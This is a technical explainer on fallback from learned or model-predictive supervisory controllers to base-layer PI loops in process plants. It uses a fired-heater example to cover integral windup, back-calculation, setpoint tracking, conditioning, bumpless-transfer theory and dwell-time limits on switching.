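# Bumpless transfer, watchdogs and fallback from learned supervisory control to base-layer control

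## What does a supervisory controller do, and what is left when it is removed?

Most large process plants and many buildings run under several layers of automatic control. In the lowest layer, simple feedback loops each hold one measurement, such as a flow or a temperature, at a target value called the setpoint. A supervisory controller is software above those loops that changes their setpoints, usually every minute or every few minutes, to save energy or to get more out of the same equipment. Operators did this by hand long before software did, and in many plants they still do. The newest supervisors are learned controllers, which make decisions using a model trained on data or in simulation.

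A supervisory controller can stop because a computer crashes, a network link drops, a sensor fails, or an operator distrusts the setpoints and switches the software off. Shedding the controller means that the loops below it no longer use its values. The fallback is the control and setpoints on which the plant then runs. Handback means only the return of control to a human operator, pilot or driver. A plant can shed its supervisor and fall back without a handback if the automatic loops carry on alone.

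### From the valve to the optimizer

*Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes four tiers. From the bottom up, they are field devices (sensors and valves), regulatory controllers that each handle one variable, "advanced" control of a whole process unit, and production control that coordinates the units. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023), a review of how industry builds its control systems, leaves out the field devices and calls the other layers regulatory, supervisory and optimization. The output of each layer is the setpoint of the layer below.

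A person often does the job of the top layer in this stack. Skogestad remarks that industry usually has no automatic optimization layer, and the lecture slides *Supervisory control* list manual control as still common. The lower layers run in a distributed control system (DCS), the networked computers that also drive the operators' screens. The base layer is all the ordinary loops and logic in the DCS that can run without a supervisor above them. It is broader than Skogestad's regulatory layer because it often includes loops that set the setpoints of other loops.

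A fired heater is a furnace that burns fuel gas to heat a liquid feed, for example from 200 to 350 °C. A flow controller measures the fuel flow and moves the fuel valve. A temperature controller measures the feed's outlet temperature and sets the flow controller's setpoint. This arrangement, in which one controller's output is another's setpoint, is called a cascade. The refinery-control consultant Allan Kern writes in *Fired Heaters* that essentially all heater fuel-gas systems have such a cascade at their core, though some use fuel pressure instead of fuel flow.

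Both controllers are normally PI controllers, with a proportional and an integral term:

u = K·e + I

Here u is the output, e is the error (the setpoint minus the measurement), and K is the gain. I is the running total of (K/Ti)·e over time, where the integral time Ti sets how fast the total grows. A DCS typically repeats the calculation every second, adding (K/Ti)·e·Δt to I at each step of length Δt.

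Suppose the temperature controller has a gain of 0.4% of the fuel-flow range per degree and an integral time of 10 minutes. If the outlet is 5 °C too cold, the proportional term raises the fuel setpoint by 2% at once, and the integral term I then climbs by 0.2% a minute for as long as the error lasts. Once the outlet has settled at 350 °C, the error and the proportional term are both zero, so the whole output is I. If the heater needs 55% of the fuel range to hold 350 °C, then I is 55%, and the controller stores that number nowhere else. Early proportional controllers had no integral term, so they settled away from the setpoint until somebody corrected a constant by hand. Instrument makers in the 1930s sold the integral term as "automatic reset" because it made that correction automatically.

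The cascade is useful when something disturbs the fuel supply. Myke King's *Practical Process Control Part 18* gives the example of a rise in fuel-gas pressure. If the temperature controller moves the valve directly, it doesn't respond until the outlet begins to warm some minutes later, and on a large heater the temperature could be off its setpoint for around 20 minutes. If a second controller regulates the fuel, it detects the disturbance almost immediately and adjusts the valve before the outlet temperature changes by more than a negligible amount.

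For this to work the inner loop has to be a good deal faster than the outer one. Skogestad's rule of thumb is a ratio of 4 at the least and preferably 10 between their time constants, where the time constant τ is the time a loop takes to complete 63% of a change. The 4 has a neat derivation. Treat both loops as first-order, with time constants τ₁ (outer) and τ₂ (inner), and the combined system behaves according to the roots of

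τ₁τ₂s² + τ₁s + 1 = 0

The roots are real, and the loops do not make each other oscillate, only if τ₁² ≥ 4τ₁τ₂, or τ₁/τ₂ ≥ 4. This separation slows the outer loops. In a stack of four loops with a ratio of 10 between neighbours, if the innermost is a flow loop with a time constant of 10 seconds, the outermost has a time constant of 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours.

Now a learned controller replaces the temperature controller. It reads the outlet temperature, the feed rate and any other inputs its designers chose, and writes a new setpoint to the fuel-flow controller every 60 seconds. The setpoint is currently 55% of range, and the outlet is at 350 °C. The flow controller works as before. If its time constant is 10 seconds, it completes 99.8% of any change before the next setpoint arrives. The temperature controller is still configured in the DCS, but its output isn't connected to anything.

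### Model predictive control and learned control

The established way to do this supervisory job is model predictive control (MPC). An MPC program contains a dynamic model of the process. At each step it reads the current measurements, predicts the process some way ahead, and searches for the series of moves with the lowest cost, typically a sum such as

Σ [ Q·(y − y_s)² + R·(Δu)² ]

where y − y_s is the distance from the setpoint, Δu is the size of each move, and the weights Q and R set how much each matters. It carries out the first move only, and at the next step it solves the whole problem again. Limits on valves and temperatures go into the search as constraints. Industry has used MPC since the 1970s. It became common in refining and petrochemicals at the end of the 1980s and has spread more slowly elsewhere than its supporters expected. In a plant it normally sits on top of the PI loops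 and, as Alford and Buckbee (2020) put it in *Industrial Process Control Systems*, "drives the setpoints of the lower-level regulatory controllers".

A learned controller may not use search. In reinforcement learning, the most common route, a program tries actions on a process or a simulation of one, receives a score for the results, and adjusts a policy, which is a function from the current state of the process to the next action. The heavy computing is done before the policy goes into service. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) consider the approach attractive for setpoint scheduling, where prices and demand are hard to model. They also note that standard methods do not guarantee stability or provide offset-free tracking, the exact return to setpoint that a PI controller gets from its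 integral term. The usual framework for constraints satisfies them only on average, which they call typically insufficient for most engineering systems.

Some learning controllers learn a model and then run MPC on it, so the line between the two methods is not sharp. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compares one of these with a conventional MPC, each run for a month in the same occupied house in Indiana. Each wrote an hourly temperature setpoint to a heat pump's thermostat. Compared with a constant setpoint, MPC saved 18.1% of the heating energy and the learning controller 20.9%, a difference well within the noise. Part of the learning controller's saving came from keeping the house colder. After adjustment for indoor temperature, the savings were 11.3% for MPC and 8.0% for the learning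 controller, again not reliably different.

The learned controller kept the house so cool at the start that an occupant filed a complaint on the second day. It retrained itself every night, and one of its parameters, the area through which sunshine warms the house, drifted below zero. The model then treated sunshine as cooling the house, but the controller still saved energy. The two trials took place in one house in different winters, so they cannot rank the methods, but they show that a learned controller can run tolerably for weeks on a model that is physically wrong.

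MPC has similar problems. Skogestad lists among its shortcomings the cost of obtaining and maintaining a full dynamic model, and an ad hoc treatment of errors in that model. He also cites a 1978 paper by John Doyle reporting that a closely related class of controllers has no guaranteed stability margins, though he adds that such controllers are usually robust in practice when properly tuned. Many failures are unrelated to the algorithm. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison of advanced controllers in a commercial test building in which the failures often came from communication errors in the software interface. In their own trial, only 23 days of the month when the learned controller ran were usable after they dropped days with communication trouble or fewer than 20 hours of operation.

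Model predictive control (MPC) and a policy with no internal model both need a fallback, for mostly the same reasons, but engineers can more easily tell when something is wrong with MPC. They can compare its forecast with what the process then did, whereas the policy produces only a setpoint, with no forecast to check.

### What remains

In the Indiana house, the heat pump maker's own controls tracked the thermostat setpoint whether or not a supervisor was running. Without a supervisor, the setpoint followed the occupants' preferences. Removing the supervisory software therefore leaves a complete heating system that is a little less economical.

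The heater is a harder case because the learned controller replaces a loop there. If it stops writing setpoints, the flow controller keeps holding 55%, and nothing controls the outlet temperature. If the feed rate then falls by 10%, the same heat goes into less liquid, the temperature rise grows from 150 °C to about 167 °C, and the outlet heads for roughly 367 °C. Kern warns that on some heaters, such as those that feed hydrocracking reactors, a temperature spike could start a runaway reaction. To restore temperature control, a person or an automatic system has to reconnect the temperature controller by changing the flow controller's mode, which determines where its setpoint comes from. Even less is left when a supervisor moves valves directly, as some MPC systems do for some of their outputs, because the valves then stay where they were.

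Where a supervisor writes its values therefore matters as much as how capable it is, because that determines which protections apply to them. Kern recommends placing the overrides that cut back fuel, for instance when the furnace runs short of oxygen, between the temperature controller and the flow controller. These overrides still apply to a learned controller whose values enter above them, but one that writes directly to the flow controller's setpoint can bypass them, leaving the plant less protected than it was without supervision.

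Plants usually do have a base layer worth returning to. Skogestad points out that a new plant seldom has a dynamic model ready at startup, so it starts on simple loops, and engineers consider MPC only if those prove unsatisfactory. But these loops are tuned for particular conditions. King calculates that on a heater whose inner loop controls fuel pressure, going from four lit burners to five can shift the temperature response by 25%, enough to require retuning. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), a simulation study, runs an AI agent and other supervisors above the same simple loops, whose fixed gains are deliberately not tuned for feed rates 20% above or below normal. If a supervisor moves a plant far from its usual conditions and is then removed, the base layer may have to control a process it was not tuned for.

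Some processes also have a safety instrumented system, which Alford and Buckbee describe as a parallel control system, generally on dedicated hardware or specialized controllers, that puts a hazardous process into a safe state. Each of its functions is a single interlock or trip, such as a pressure switch that forces a fuel valve shut. Fallback does not replace this system. After a shed, the heater keeps burning at much the same rate under different control, whereas a trip puts out the fire or, in the milder version that Kern favours when the heater itself is sound, cuts it to a minimum flame. The base layer can also fail, and the interlock has to work whichever controller is supplying the setpoint. The interlock does not replace fallback either, because a plant that relies on trips whenever its supervisor performs badly will have a shutdown each time.

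For the heater, then, a sound fallback needs four things:

1. Something must detect that the learned controller has stopped or gone wrong. Seen from the flow controller, a crashed supervisor and one that keeps writing 55% are identical.
2. The transfer must be smooth. The temperature controller has been idle, and unless its integral term has followed the live setpoint in the meantime (output tracking), its first output may be nowhere near 55%. The jump that results is a bump: a sudden change that comes from the switch of controllers and not from the process.
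3. The plant must have a sensible place to go. The 55% is right only for the present feed rate, and 350 °C is right only if the rest of the plant still needs it.
4. An operator must know that it has happened, and what is now in control.

The fourth is the easiest to leave out of a design, since the loops will run without it. Kern reports that operators interviewed after heater incidents frequently describe the control configuration and its screens as confusing. The heaters he describes have several overrides and selectors, some above the main controller and some below. An operator who needs to control the fuel valve manually may find several ways to do it, some of which may not work, depending on how the others are set. Kern recommends keeping the temperature-to-flow cascade plain on the main operating screen and putting the refinements on a more detailed one. A learned controller adds one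 more possible source for the same setpoint, and after a shed the operator has to see at a glance that the learned controller is no longer supplying it.

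## Why does changing controllers disturb the plant, and how does output tracking prevent it?

While the learned controller sets the heater's fuel flow, the idle temperature controller usually goes on adding to its integral term every second, even though its output is disconnected. In normal service, a larger integral means more fuel, a hotter outlet and a smaller error, which limits the integral. With the output disconnected, a lasting error keeps moving the integral in one direction until the error changes sign. 20-sim's *Anti-Windup*, a manual page for a simulation package, describes integral action as an unstable mode that causes no difficulty while the loop is closed.

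### The bump

Suppose the temperature controller is tuned more tightly than before, with a gain K of 2% of the fuel range per °C and an integral time Ti of 300 seconds. An error of 1 °C then moves the integral by K/Ti = 0.0067 percentage points per second, or 0.4 points a minute. The setpoint is 350 °C, the fuel is at 55%, and the integral was also 55% when the learned controller took over. After the learned controller has run the outlet at 351 °C for 32.5 minutes, the idle temperature controller's integral has fallen by 13 points to 42%.

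A slight rise in the feed rate now cools the outlet to 349 °C, the learned controller's computer crashes, and an operator reconnects the temperature controller. Its first output is

u = K·e + I = 2 × 1 + 42 = 44%

The flow controller was holding 55%. Fuel drops by 11 points within seconds, which removes a fifth of the heat when the outlet is already too cold.

The size of the disturbance depends on the process. This example assumes that the outlet follows the fuel with a five-minute time constant and no dead time, that heat is proportional to fuel, and that 55% would have held the outlet at 349 °C. Solving the heater and controller equations together gives a low of about 345.4 °C just under two minutes after the switch, and the outlet is still about 1 °C too cold after ten minutes. The dead time in a real heater makes the dip deeper.

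Freezing the integral while the controller is idle would stop the drift, but if the feed rate has risen since the learned controller took over, the frozen value is wrong for the heater's current conditions.

### Back-calculation

The usual remedy feeds the output in use back into the idle controller. If u_used is the fuel setpoint that the flow controller is actually following and u_own = K·e + I is the idle controller's own output, the integral changes according to

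dI/dt = (K/Ti)·e + (1/Tt)·(u_used − u_own)

The added term pushes the integral up when the idle output is too low and down when it is too high. The tracking time Tt sets how strongly it pushes. Engineers call this method back-calculation or tracking. It needs no separate switch because the added term is zero whenever the controller's own output is in use. The chapter *PID Control* (Åström and Hägglund, 2006) describes this as a great advantage in systems with many selectors and cascades.

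In the heater, with Tt = 30 seconds, the gap of 11 points initially raises the integral by about 0.37 points per second. The gap closes exponentially with a time constant of 30 seconds, so after two minutes less than 2% of the change is left. But the gap does not close completely, because the ordinary integral term is still adding its 0.0067 points per second. The two terms balance when

u_own − u_used = Tt·K·e/Ti = 30 × 2 × 1 / 300 = 0.2 points

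If the learned controller fails now, fuel moves from 55% to 55.2%. The bump is 0.2 points instead of 11.

Switching from automatic to manual also requires tracking, because the operator's manual station stores its own value. *Implementation*, a later chapter of Åström and Hägglund's book, shows a circuit in which that value tracks the automatic output and the PI controller tracks the manual output. Switching is then smooth in both directions, even if the error is not zero at the time.

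Other controllers avoid a stored total altogether. An incremental algorithm calculates only the change in output at each step,

Δu = K·(e_now − e_before) + (K·Δt/Ti)·e_now

and adds it to whatever output is in use. The catch is e_before. The course notes *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* work through a small laboratory heater that runs at 25% power in manual for 100 seconds and then goes to automatic. In one version of the code, the previous error is still at its starting value of zero when the switch comes, so the algorithm treats the whole error as a sudden change. With the gains in the notes, an error of 6 °C is enough to send the heater from 25% to full power in one step. The corrected version takes the setpoint out of the proportional term and starts from 25%. Its integral term is still strong, though: at the same error it adds 15 points every five seconds, so the heater could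 be at full power 25 seconds later if the temperature had hardly moved.

### The same term at a valve limit

A valve at its limit breaks the control loop, just as a change of mode does. Suppose an override caps the fuel at 60% while a surge of feed keeps the outlet 5 °C too cold for ten minutes. The temperature controller's integral rises by 2 points a minute, from 60% to 80%, with no effect on the fuel. This buildup is called windup. When the surge ends, the outlet swings to 5 °C too hot. The proportional term is now −10%, so the output is 70% and the fuel stays at its cap. The outlet must stay too hot for another five minutes before the integral falls far enough for the fuel to start coming down.

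Åström and Murray simulate integral windup in a car's cruise control in *PID Control* (2020). The car slows down when it reaches a steep hill at 5 seconds, and the controller opens the throttle fully. Speed is back at its setpoint by 25 seconds, but the integral is by then so large that the throttle stays open, and the car overshoots and settles only at 40 seconds. Early batch reactors had a windup problem closer to that of the idle heater controller. According to Control Global's *The power of external-reset feedback*, operators charged the reactor cold with the temperature controller in automatic and a separate valve shutting off the steam. The integral had reached its maximum by the time they opened that valve, so the steam control valve stayed wide open until the temperature had passed its setpoint.

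In back-calculation, u_used is the limit. For the capped heater, the output settles at 61%, one point above the cap, and the fuel comes down promptly when the outlet warms. Sala (2023), in *Controladores PID con "tracking mode"*, gives one tracking equation that covers a saturated valve, a change between manual and automatic, and a controller that switches between inactive and active during startup or recovery from a failure. The first use is conventionally called anti-windup and the other two bumpless transfer.

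Early controllers needed neither output tracking nor separate protection against windup. The motor that moved the valve also did the integrating, so integration stopped when the valve stopped. Åström and Hägglund report that makers of later analog instruments knew about windup but often kept their solutions as trade secrets, and that engineers rediscovered the problem when they began writing controllers as software.

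When the output is at a limit, a common alternative is to freeze the integral. The PID block described in Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* does this at the maximum and minimum output, but in manual it back-calculates the integral so the output matches the value in use. If the controller has no integral term, the block instead adjusts a constant bias, which keeps its last value after the return to automatic.

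### How fast should the idle controller track?

The leftover bump is proportional to Tt, which suggests making Tt as small as possible. A short Tt also helps when a supervisor writes a new setpoint every minute. Thirty seconds after a 5-point move, an idle controller with Tt = 30 seconds is still 1.8 points behind. With Tt = 300 seconds, it is still 4.1 points behind at 60 seconds, when the next move arrives.

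Measurement noise limits how small Tt can be. If Tt is a single one-second step, the DCS recalculates the integral from the latest reading alone. The output matches at the switch, but a reading that is 0.5 °C off leaves the integral 1 point off, and that error remains after the noise has gone. A Tt of 30 seconds averages over many readings. With a small Tt, noise can also pull the output off a valve limit unnecessarily. Åström and Hägglund recommend a Tt below Ti and, if the controller has a derivative term, above the derivative time Td. They also cite the rule of thumb Tt = √(Ti·Td), which doesn't work for a PI controller because its Td is zero.

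For PI controllers, the common rule is Tt = Ti. Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Windup in PID Control*, tested this rule in simulation on processes with a lag and a dead time, at many degrees of saturation. When a temporary disturbance had driven the valve to its limit, the best Tt was always shorter than Ti, and for mild saturation it was only one sampling interval long. In one example, an optimized Tt cut the accumulated error by 38% compared with Tt = Ti.

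For setpoint changes, by contrast, Tt = Ti was best for tightly tuned controllers on processes with little dead time when the valve hit its limit on the way to the new setpoint. Correcting the integral at once gave up to 65% more accumulated error. Faster correction can lower the controller's output too early. In the capped heater with Tt = 30 seconds, for example, the integral settles at 51%, so if the outlet warms quickly, the fuel starts to fall while the outlet is still 4.5 °C too cold. With Tt = Ti, the integral settles at 60% and the fuel stays at its cap until the outlet reaches the setpoint. Caparroz and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. They studied saturated valves, not changes of controller, so their results are only a guide to the trade-off for an idle loop.

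An error in the tracking signal can do more harm than a poor choice of Tt. 20-sim warns that an external tracking signal must have the same scaling as the controller's output, or tracking will act during normal operation. Suppose the heater's tracking signal is the measured fuel flow, and the flow meter reads 2 points below the setpoint. With Tt = 30 seconds, the tracking term subtracts 0.067 points per second from the integral even when the temperature controller is in charge. The ordinary integral term balances this only when the error is 10 °C, so the outlet settles at 340 °C. A DCS avoids this problem because the tracking signals passed between its blocks carry the setpoint in use.

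### Letting the setpoint follow the measurement

The remaining bump comes from the error. Åström and Murray note that tracking would be ideal if the integral's normal input were zero. A DCS can make it zero through setpoint tracking, which continually sets the idle loop's setpoint equal to its measurement. In the heater, the temperature setpoint becomes 349 °C, so the error is zero, back-calculation brings the integral to exactly 55%, and the first output after the switch is 55%.

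Setpoint tracking alone is not enough. It holds the error at zero, so without back-calculation the integral would stay where it was when tracking began. If that was 42%, the first output would be 42%, a larger drop than before.

The drawback is that the loop loses the operator's old target. Before the learned controller took over, somebody had chosen 350 °C, perhaps for a reason downstream. After the shed, the loop holds the outlet at its temperature at the moment of switching. If the learned controller was running the outlet close to a limit, the base layer now holds it there without the supervision that made that position safe. If a disturbance was passing through, the loop holds a temperature that nobody chose. The DCS can store the old target separately, but then somebody has to decide whether and how quickly to return to it.

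### The conditioning technique

*Conditioning technique, a general anti-windup and bumpless transfer method* (1987), by Hanus, Kinnaert and Henrotte, takes a different approach to the mismatch, starting from the setpoint. It describes a general way to build a controller that accounts for any difference between its calculated output and the input the process actually receives. The paper covers nonlinear controllers with several inputs and outputs, and presents automatic initialization of a controller as one application.

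For a PI controller the idea takes two lines. The realizable reference r* is the setpoint that would have made the controller produce the output in use:

u_used = K·(r* − y) + I, so r* = r + (u_used − u_own)/K

where r is the real setpoint and y the measurement. For the heater with its stale integral, r* = 350 + (55 − 44)/2 = 355.5 °C. The controller then integrates r* − y in place of the real error. Substituting r* gives

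dI/dt = (K/Ti)·e + (1/Ti)·(u_used − u_own) = (1/Ti)·(u_used − I)

This is back-calculation with Tt = Ti. The integral is then the output in use, smoothed with a time constant of Ti, whatever the error. On the heater, the integral settles at 55% while the controller's own output is 57%, so switching to that controller makes the output jump by 2 points.

That looks worse than the 0.2 points from Tt = 30 seconds, and Åström and Hägglund say that a tracking time equal to Ti is often too large. Peng, Vrancic and Hanus (1996) disagree in *Anti-windup, bumpless, and conditioned transfer techniques for PID controllers*, where they consider the conditioning technique the most suitable protection against windup in usual applications. When the limits on the process input are too restrictive, they propose an adjustable method, tuned to a compromise between conditioning and the incremental algorithm.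 They also prefer what they call conditioned transfer to bumpless transfer.

The conditioning technique has been criticized as short-sighted because the process can overshoot if the controller output hits its upper limit and then its lower one. Vrančić, Huba and colleagues (2024), in *Discussion on the short sightedness phenomenon of the conditioning technique*, reproduced this case with a purely proportional controller, which has no integral to wind up, and got practically the same overshoot. They attribute the overshoot to the limits and the high gain. The test is fair, but it covers only one simulated process, and most of the praise for conditioning cited here comes from people who developed it.

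### A smooth switch and a small disturbance

It makes sense to accept a jump because of what happens after the switch. The table is for the same heater at the same moment, with the outlet at 349 °C, the operator's setpoint at 350 °C and fuel at 55%. The last column comes from the simple five-minute model used earlier.

| Preparation of the idle controller | Integral at the switch | First output | Outlet five minutes later |
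|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 44% | 347.1 °C |
| Output tracking, Tt = 30 s | 53.2% | 55.2% | 349.6 °C |
| Output and setpoint tracking | 55% | 55% | 349.0 °C |
| Conditioning (Tt = Ti = 300 s) | 55% | 57% | 350.0 °C |

The smoothest switch leaves the outlet temperature where it was, because the loop no longer has the old setpoint. Output tracking with a short Tt is nearly as smooth but slow to bring the outlet to its setpoint. It keeps the total output near 55% by lowering the integral to offset the proportional term. As the outlet warms, the proportional term shrinks and the integral has to rise again, which it does slowly. Conditioning leaves the integral at the value the heater needs, so the 2-point jump is ordinary proportional action. The controller responds as it would if an operator had moved the setpoint from 349 to 350 °C, and removes 95% of the error in under three minutes.

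But the jump grows with the error. If the outlet were 10 °C too cold, fuel would jump by 20 points, to 75%, compared with 2 points for tracking with Tt = 30 seconds. When a plant falls back from supervisory control close to an operating limit, the slow recovery is better than a large jump. Near the setpoint, neither method has much of a drawback.

Even after a smooth switch, the outlet temperature can be disturbed by a change made before it. Suppose 60% fuel was holding the outlet at 350 °C, and the learned controller cut the fuel to 55% a few seconds before it failed. The temperature controller takes over at 55% without a bump, and it sees no error because the outlet has not yet cooled. But the 5-point cut would eventually cool the outlet by about 12 °C if the temperature controller did not correct for it, and the controller has to make that whole correction after the switch.

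Output tracking also copies the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a faulty learned controller cuts the fuel from 55% to 30%, and the system falls back to the base-layer controller one minute later. Ignoring the error that builds up in that minute, an idle base-layer controller with Tt = 30 seconds will have followed the fuel down to about 33%. With Tt = 300 seconds, it will still be at about 50%, so the switch will restore most of the lost heat in one step. That bump is large, but it helps in this case. How closely the idle controller should follow the supervisor therefore depends partly on how quickly the control system can detect a supervisor fault.

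## What can be guaranteed when the two controllers are of different kinds?

A PI controller carries one number from step to step, its integral, so a smooth transfer depends on setting that number well. Other controllers carry more. A derivative filter adds a second number, an MPC program keeps estimates of disturbances, and a neural policy may keep nothing at all or, if its network has memory, hundreds of values. Together these numbers are the controller's state. For any linear controller, the state x and the output u follow

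dx/dt = A·x + B·e

u = C·x + D·e

In state-space form, a PI controller has I as its state, with A = 0, B = K/Ti, C = 1 and D = K. In the general problem, the running controller may be a black box that nobody can write down as equations, and the idle one has a different structure. The switch can come at any moment, including during a disturbance.

### Where the transient comes from

In 1989 Campo, Morari and Nett set out a general theory for linear controllers that treats windup and bumpless transfer as one problem. They multiply the difference between the controller's calculated output and the input the plant actually receives by constant gains and feed the result back to the controller, which limits the drift of its state. Back-calculation is the simplest example, with one gain, 1/Tt.

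Yamé and Kinnaert (2007), in *On Bumps and Reduction of Switching Transients in Multicontroller Systems*, work out what the drift costs. They compare the real plant with an imaginary one in which the new controller has been connected all along. At the moment of switching, ts, the two differ by a mismatch Δ in the combined state of plant and controller. Both obey the same equations from then on, so the difference between them is

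Φ(t − ts)·Δ

where Φ describes how the loop with the new controller settles when nothing disturbs it. If Δ is zero there is no transient, even if the process input jumps at the switch. If Δ is not zero, matching the two outputs does not remove the transient. This explains why conditioning, with its 2-point jump, brought the heater back to its setpoint sooner than a smooth switch did.

The formula also gives a modest guarantee for a linear plant whose valves stay off their limits. If the new controller stabilizes the plant, Φ decays to zero, so the plant eventually settles after a single switch, whatever the old controller was and whatever it had done. The guarantee puts no useful limit on the swing before the plant settles.

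To reduce the swing, the designer can choose the new controller's state at the moment of the switch. Paxman and Vinnicombe, in *Stability of Reset Switching Systems*, give the best choice for a linear plant whose own state x_G is measured or estimated:

x_K = −P₂₂⁻¹·P₂₁·x_G

P₂₁ and P₂₂ are blocks of a matrix P, which solves AᵀP + PA = −Q. Here A describes the plant and the new controller connected together, and Q sets which deviations count. For the heater's simple five-minute model, with Q counting only the squared temperature error, P₂₁ is zero. The best integral is then the fuel that will eventually hold the outlet at 350 °C, about 55.4%, however far the outlet is from its setpoint at the switch. Conditioning needed no model and still came close, at 55%, because the fuel had been steady for a long time. If the learned controller had been moving the fuel about, conditioning would have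 stored an average of its recent moves, but the formula would still give 55.4%, provided the heater model was right.

### Preparing the idle controller

An engineer testing a new digital controller beside an old analog one may know the old one only roughly and have no access to its state. For this case, Graebe and Ahlen (1996), in *Dynamic transfer among alternative controllers and its relation to antiwindup controller design*, treat the idle controller as a process to be controlled. A small extra controller adjusts the idle controller's input until the idle controller's output matches the live control signal. A second loop of the same kind handles transfer in the other direction. The scheme does not assume that the plant is steady, so the engineer can switch straight back if the new controller starts to drive the plant unstable.

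Turner and Walker (2000) also adjust the idle controller's input, but they derive the adjustment from a cost. If α is the signal that the idle controller receives in place of the real error e, they minimize

∫ [ W_u·(u_idle − u_live)² + W_e·(α − e)² ] dt

The first term pulls the idle controller's output toward the live controller's, and the second keeps α near the real error so that the idle controller's state stays reasonable. The solution is a constant feedback gain, which is easy to run.

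However, this kind of bumpless transfer depends on an accurate model of the idle controller. Zheng's 2006 thesis, *Steady-State Bumpless Transfer Under Controller Uncertainty*, found that when the installed controller differs from its model, the idle output does not converge to the live one. Such differences are common in plants, and Zheng, Basar and Bentsman (2009) list causes including software errors, varying scan times in programmable controllers and old, undocumented clusters of PID loops. They add that even a pronounced mismatch usually causes no trouble in normal operation, so it can go unnoticed for years. To correct for the mismatch, Zheng adds a compensator that also uses the idle controller's actual output, and applies it to a boiler and turbine unit and to an induction motor.

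Zaccarian and Teel (2005), in *The L(2) (l(2)) bumpless transfer problem for linear plants*, judge the switch by the plant's response rather than the controller's output. They compare the actual response with an ideal one and require the total squared deviation, ∫ (y − y_ideal)² dt, to be finite. They attach a copy of the process's dynamics to each controller so that the controller's state evolves properly while it is disconnected. Yamé and Kinnaert object that the method may fail without a sufficiently accurate process model, or where the plant needs different models in different operating regions. Even a small total squared deviation also doesn't rule out a brief spike high enough to cause a trip.

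Cheong and Safonov, in *Bumpless Transfer for Adaptive Switching Controls*, avoid the process model altogether. They split the incoming controller into slow parts, such as an integrator, and fast parts, such as a derivative filter. At the switch they set the fast state to zero and the slow state to

x_slow = C_s⁺·[u − (D_s + D_f)·e]

where u is the process input just before the switch, C_s⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the slow part's output matrix, and the D terms are the direct gains of the two parts. This makes the output continuous, and no fast transient follows. For the heater's PI controller the rule reduces to I = u − K·e = 55 − 2 = 53%, almost the same value as output tracking with a short Tt, and the recovery is equally slow.

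Splitting the controller into slow and fast parts matters more when it has a derivative term. Cheong and Safonov's *Improved Bumpless Transfer with Slow-fast Controller Decomposition* reports a later simulation of switching an unstable process from a PID controller that could not stabilize it to one that could. A rival method that ensured only a continuous output still produced a sharp transient just after the switch, and resetting the fast state removed it. For controllers with no slow part, the paper adds a slow state that no input can change, which carries the offset needed at the switch.

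Most of these schemes need extra circuitry for each controller, which becomes cumbersome when there are many controllers. Yamé and Kinnaert instead give all the controllers one shared memory, a pair of stable filters driven by the error and by the input actually applied to the process. Each controller is a different set of output gains on the same stored values, so an idle controller with integral action cannot drift. For controllers of order n, the memory holds 2n numbers regardless of how many controllers there are.

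| Method | What the designer must know | What it guarantees for linear controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Campo, Morari and Nett | The idle controller | Normal behaviour is unchanged, and the state follows the input in use |
| Graebe and Ahlen | The idle controller, roughly; Cheong and Safonov add the process | The idle output follows the live signal, in both directions |
| Turner and Walker | The idle controller, accurately | The lowest-cost match of output and input, in one direction |
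| Zaccarian and Teel | The process, accurately | A finite squared deviation from the ideal response |
| Cheong and Safonov | The incoming controller and the last process input | A continuous output and no fast transient |
| Yamé and Kinnaert | All the controllers | One stable memory, consistent with the input in use |

When the base layer is the idle side, these methods use only the signal that the live controller sends to the process, so that controller can be a neural network, an optimizer or a person. The theory therefore works well for a shed from a black-box controller, because it needs no model of that controller. The model of the base-layer controller is available from its configuration, apart from the discrepancies that Zheng describes.

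### Two stable loops that are unstable together

A single switch to a stable loop settles, but repeated switching need not. Paxman and Vinnicombe give a small example, a lightly damped process 1/(s² + 0.2s + 1) with a controller that is only a gain, either 2 or 4. With the setpoint at zero, the output y obeys

d²y/dt² + 0.2·dy/dt + s·y = 0

where s is 3 for the lower gain and 5 for the higher. This is a weight on a spring with some friction, and the gain decides how stiff the spring is. Left alone with either spring, the swing shrinks by about 15% every 1.6 seconds.

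Suppose the system switches to the stiff spring whenever the weight is at its farthest point, and to the soft spring whenever the weight is moving fastest. The stiff spring gives the weight extra speed on the way in, and that speed carries it farther out against the soft spring. Without friction, each half-swing would be √(5/3) ≈ 1.29 times as large as the one before. With friction the factor is still about 1.10, so the swing doubles in size roughly every 12 seconds. Bumpless transfer methods that reset a controller's state can't help here, because a plain gain has no state to reset.

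Waiting longer between switches does help. The minimum wait is called the dwell time. Give each loop an energy-like function V of the state that shrinks at a rate of at least 2λ while that loop is running. At a switch, the measure changes from one loop's V to the other's, and V may rise by a factor of at most μ. After N switches in a time t,

V(t) ≤ μᴺ·e^(−2λt)·V(0)

and the state dies away if the time between switches is longer than ln μ/(2λ). In the spring example, a suitable V is (dy/dt + 0.1y)² + (s − 0.01)·y², which shrinks at exactly 0.2 per second. The factor μ is 4.99/2.99 = 1.67, so a dwell time of 2.6 seconds is enough. The destabilizing pattern switches every 0.8 seconds on average.

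Stability can be guaranteed by limiting only the average rate of switching. In *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, Hespanha and Morse allow at most N₀ + t/τ switches in any interval of length t, where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ permits an occasional burst. They prove that, for a suitable set of stable linear loops, the whole system is stable if τ is long enough. They also show that hysteresis, which permits a switch only when another controller looks better by a set margin, can make switching slow enough on average without a timer.

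The heater's loops settle in minutes, so shedding twice a day is far too infrequent to be dangerous. A failing network link that drops and recovers every few seconds could be dangerous if each recovery reconnected the supervisor.

A fixed dwell time keeps a badly performing controller in place until the time is up. Hespanha et al. (2003) warn that its performance may become unacceptable before the next switch is allowed, and that a nonlinear process may do worse. A fallback scheme should therefore impose the wait only on the return to the learned controller. The system can drop the learned controller at any moment, but must then stay in fallback for a minimum time.

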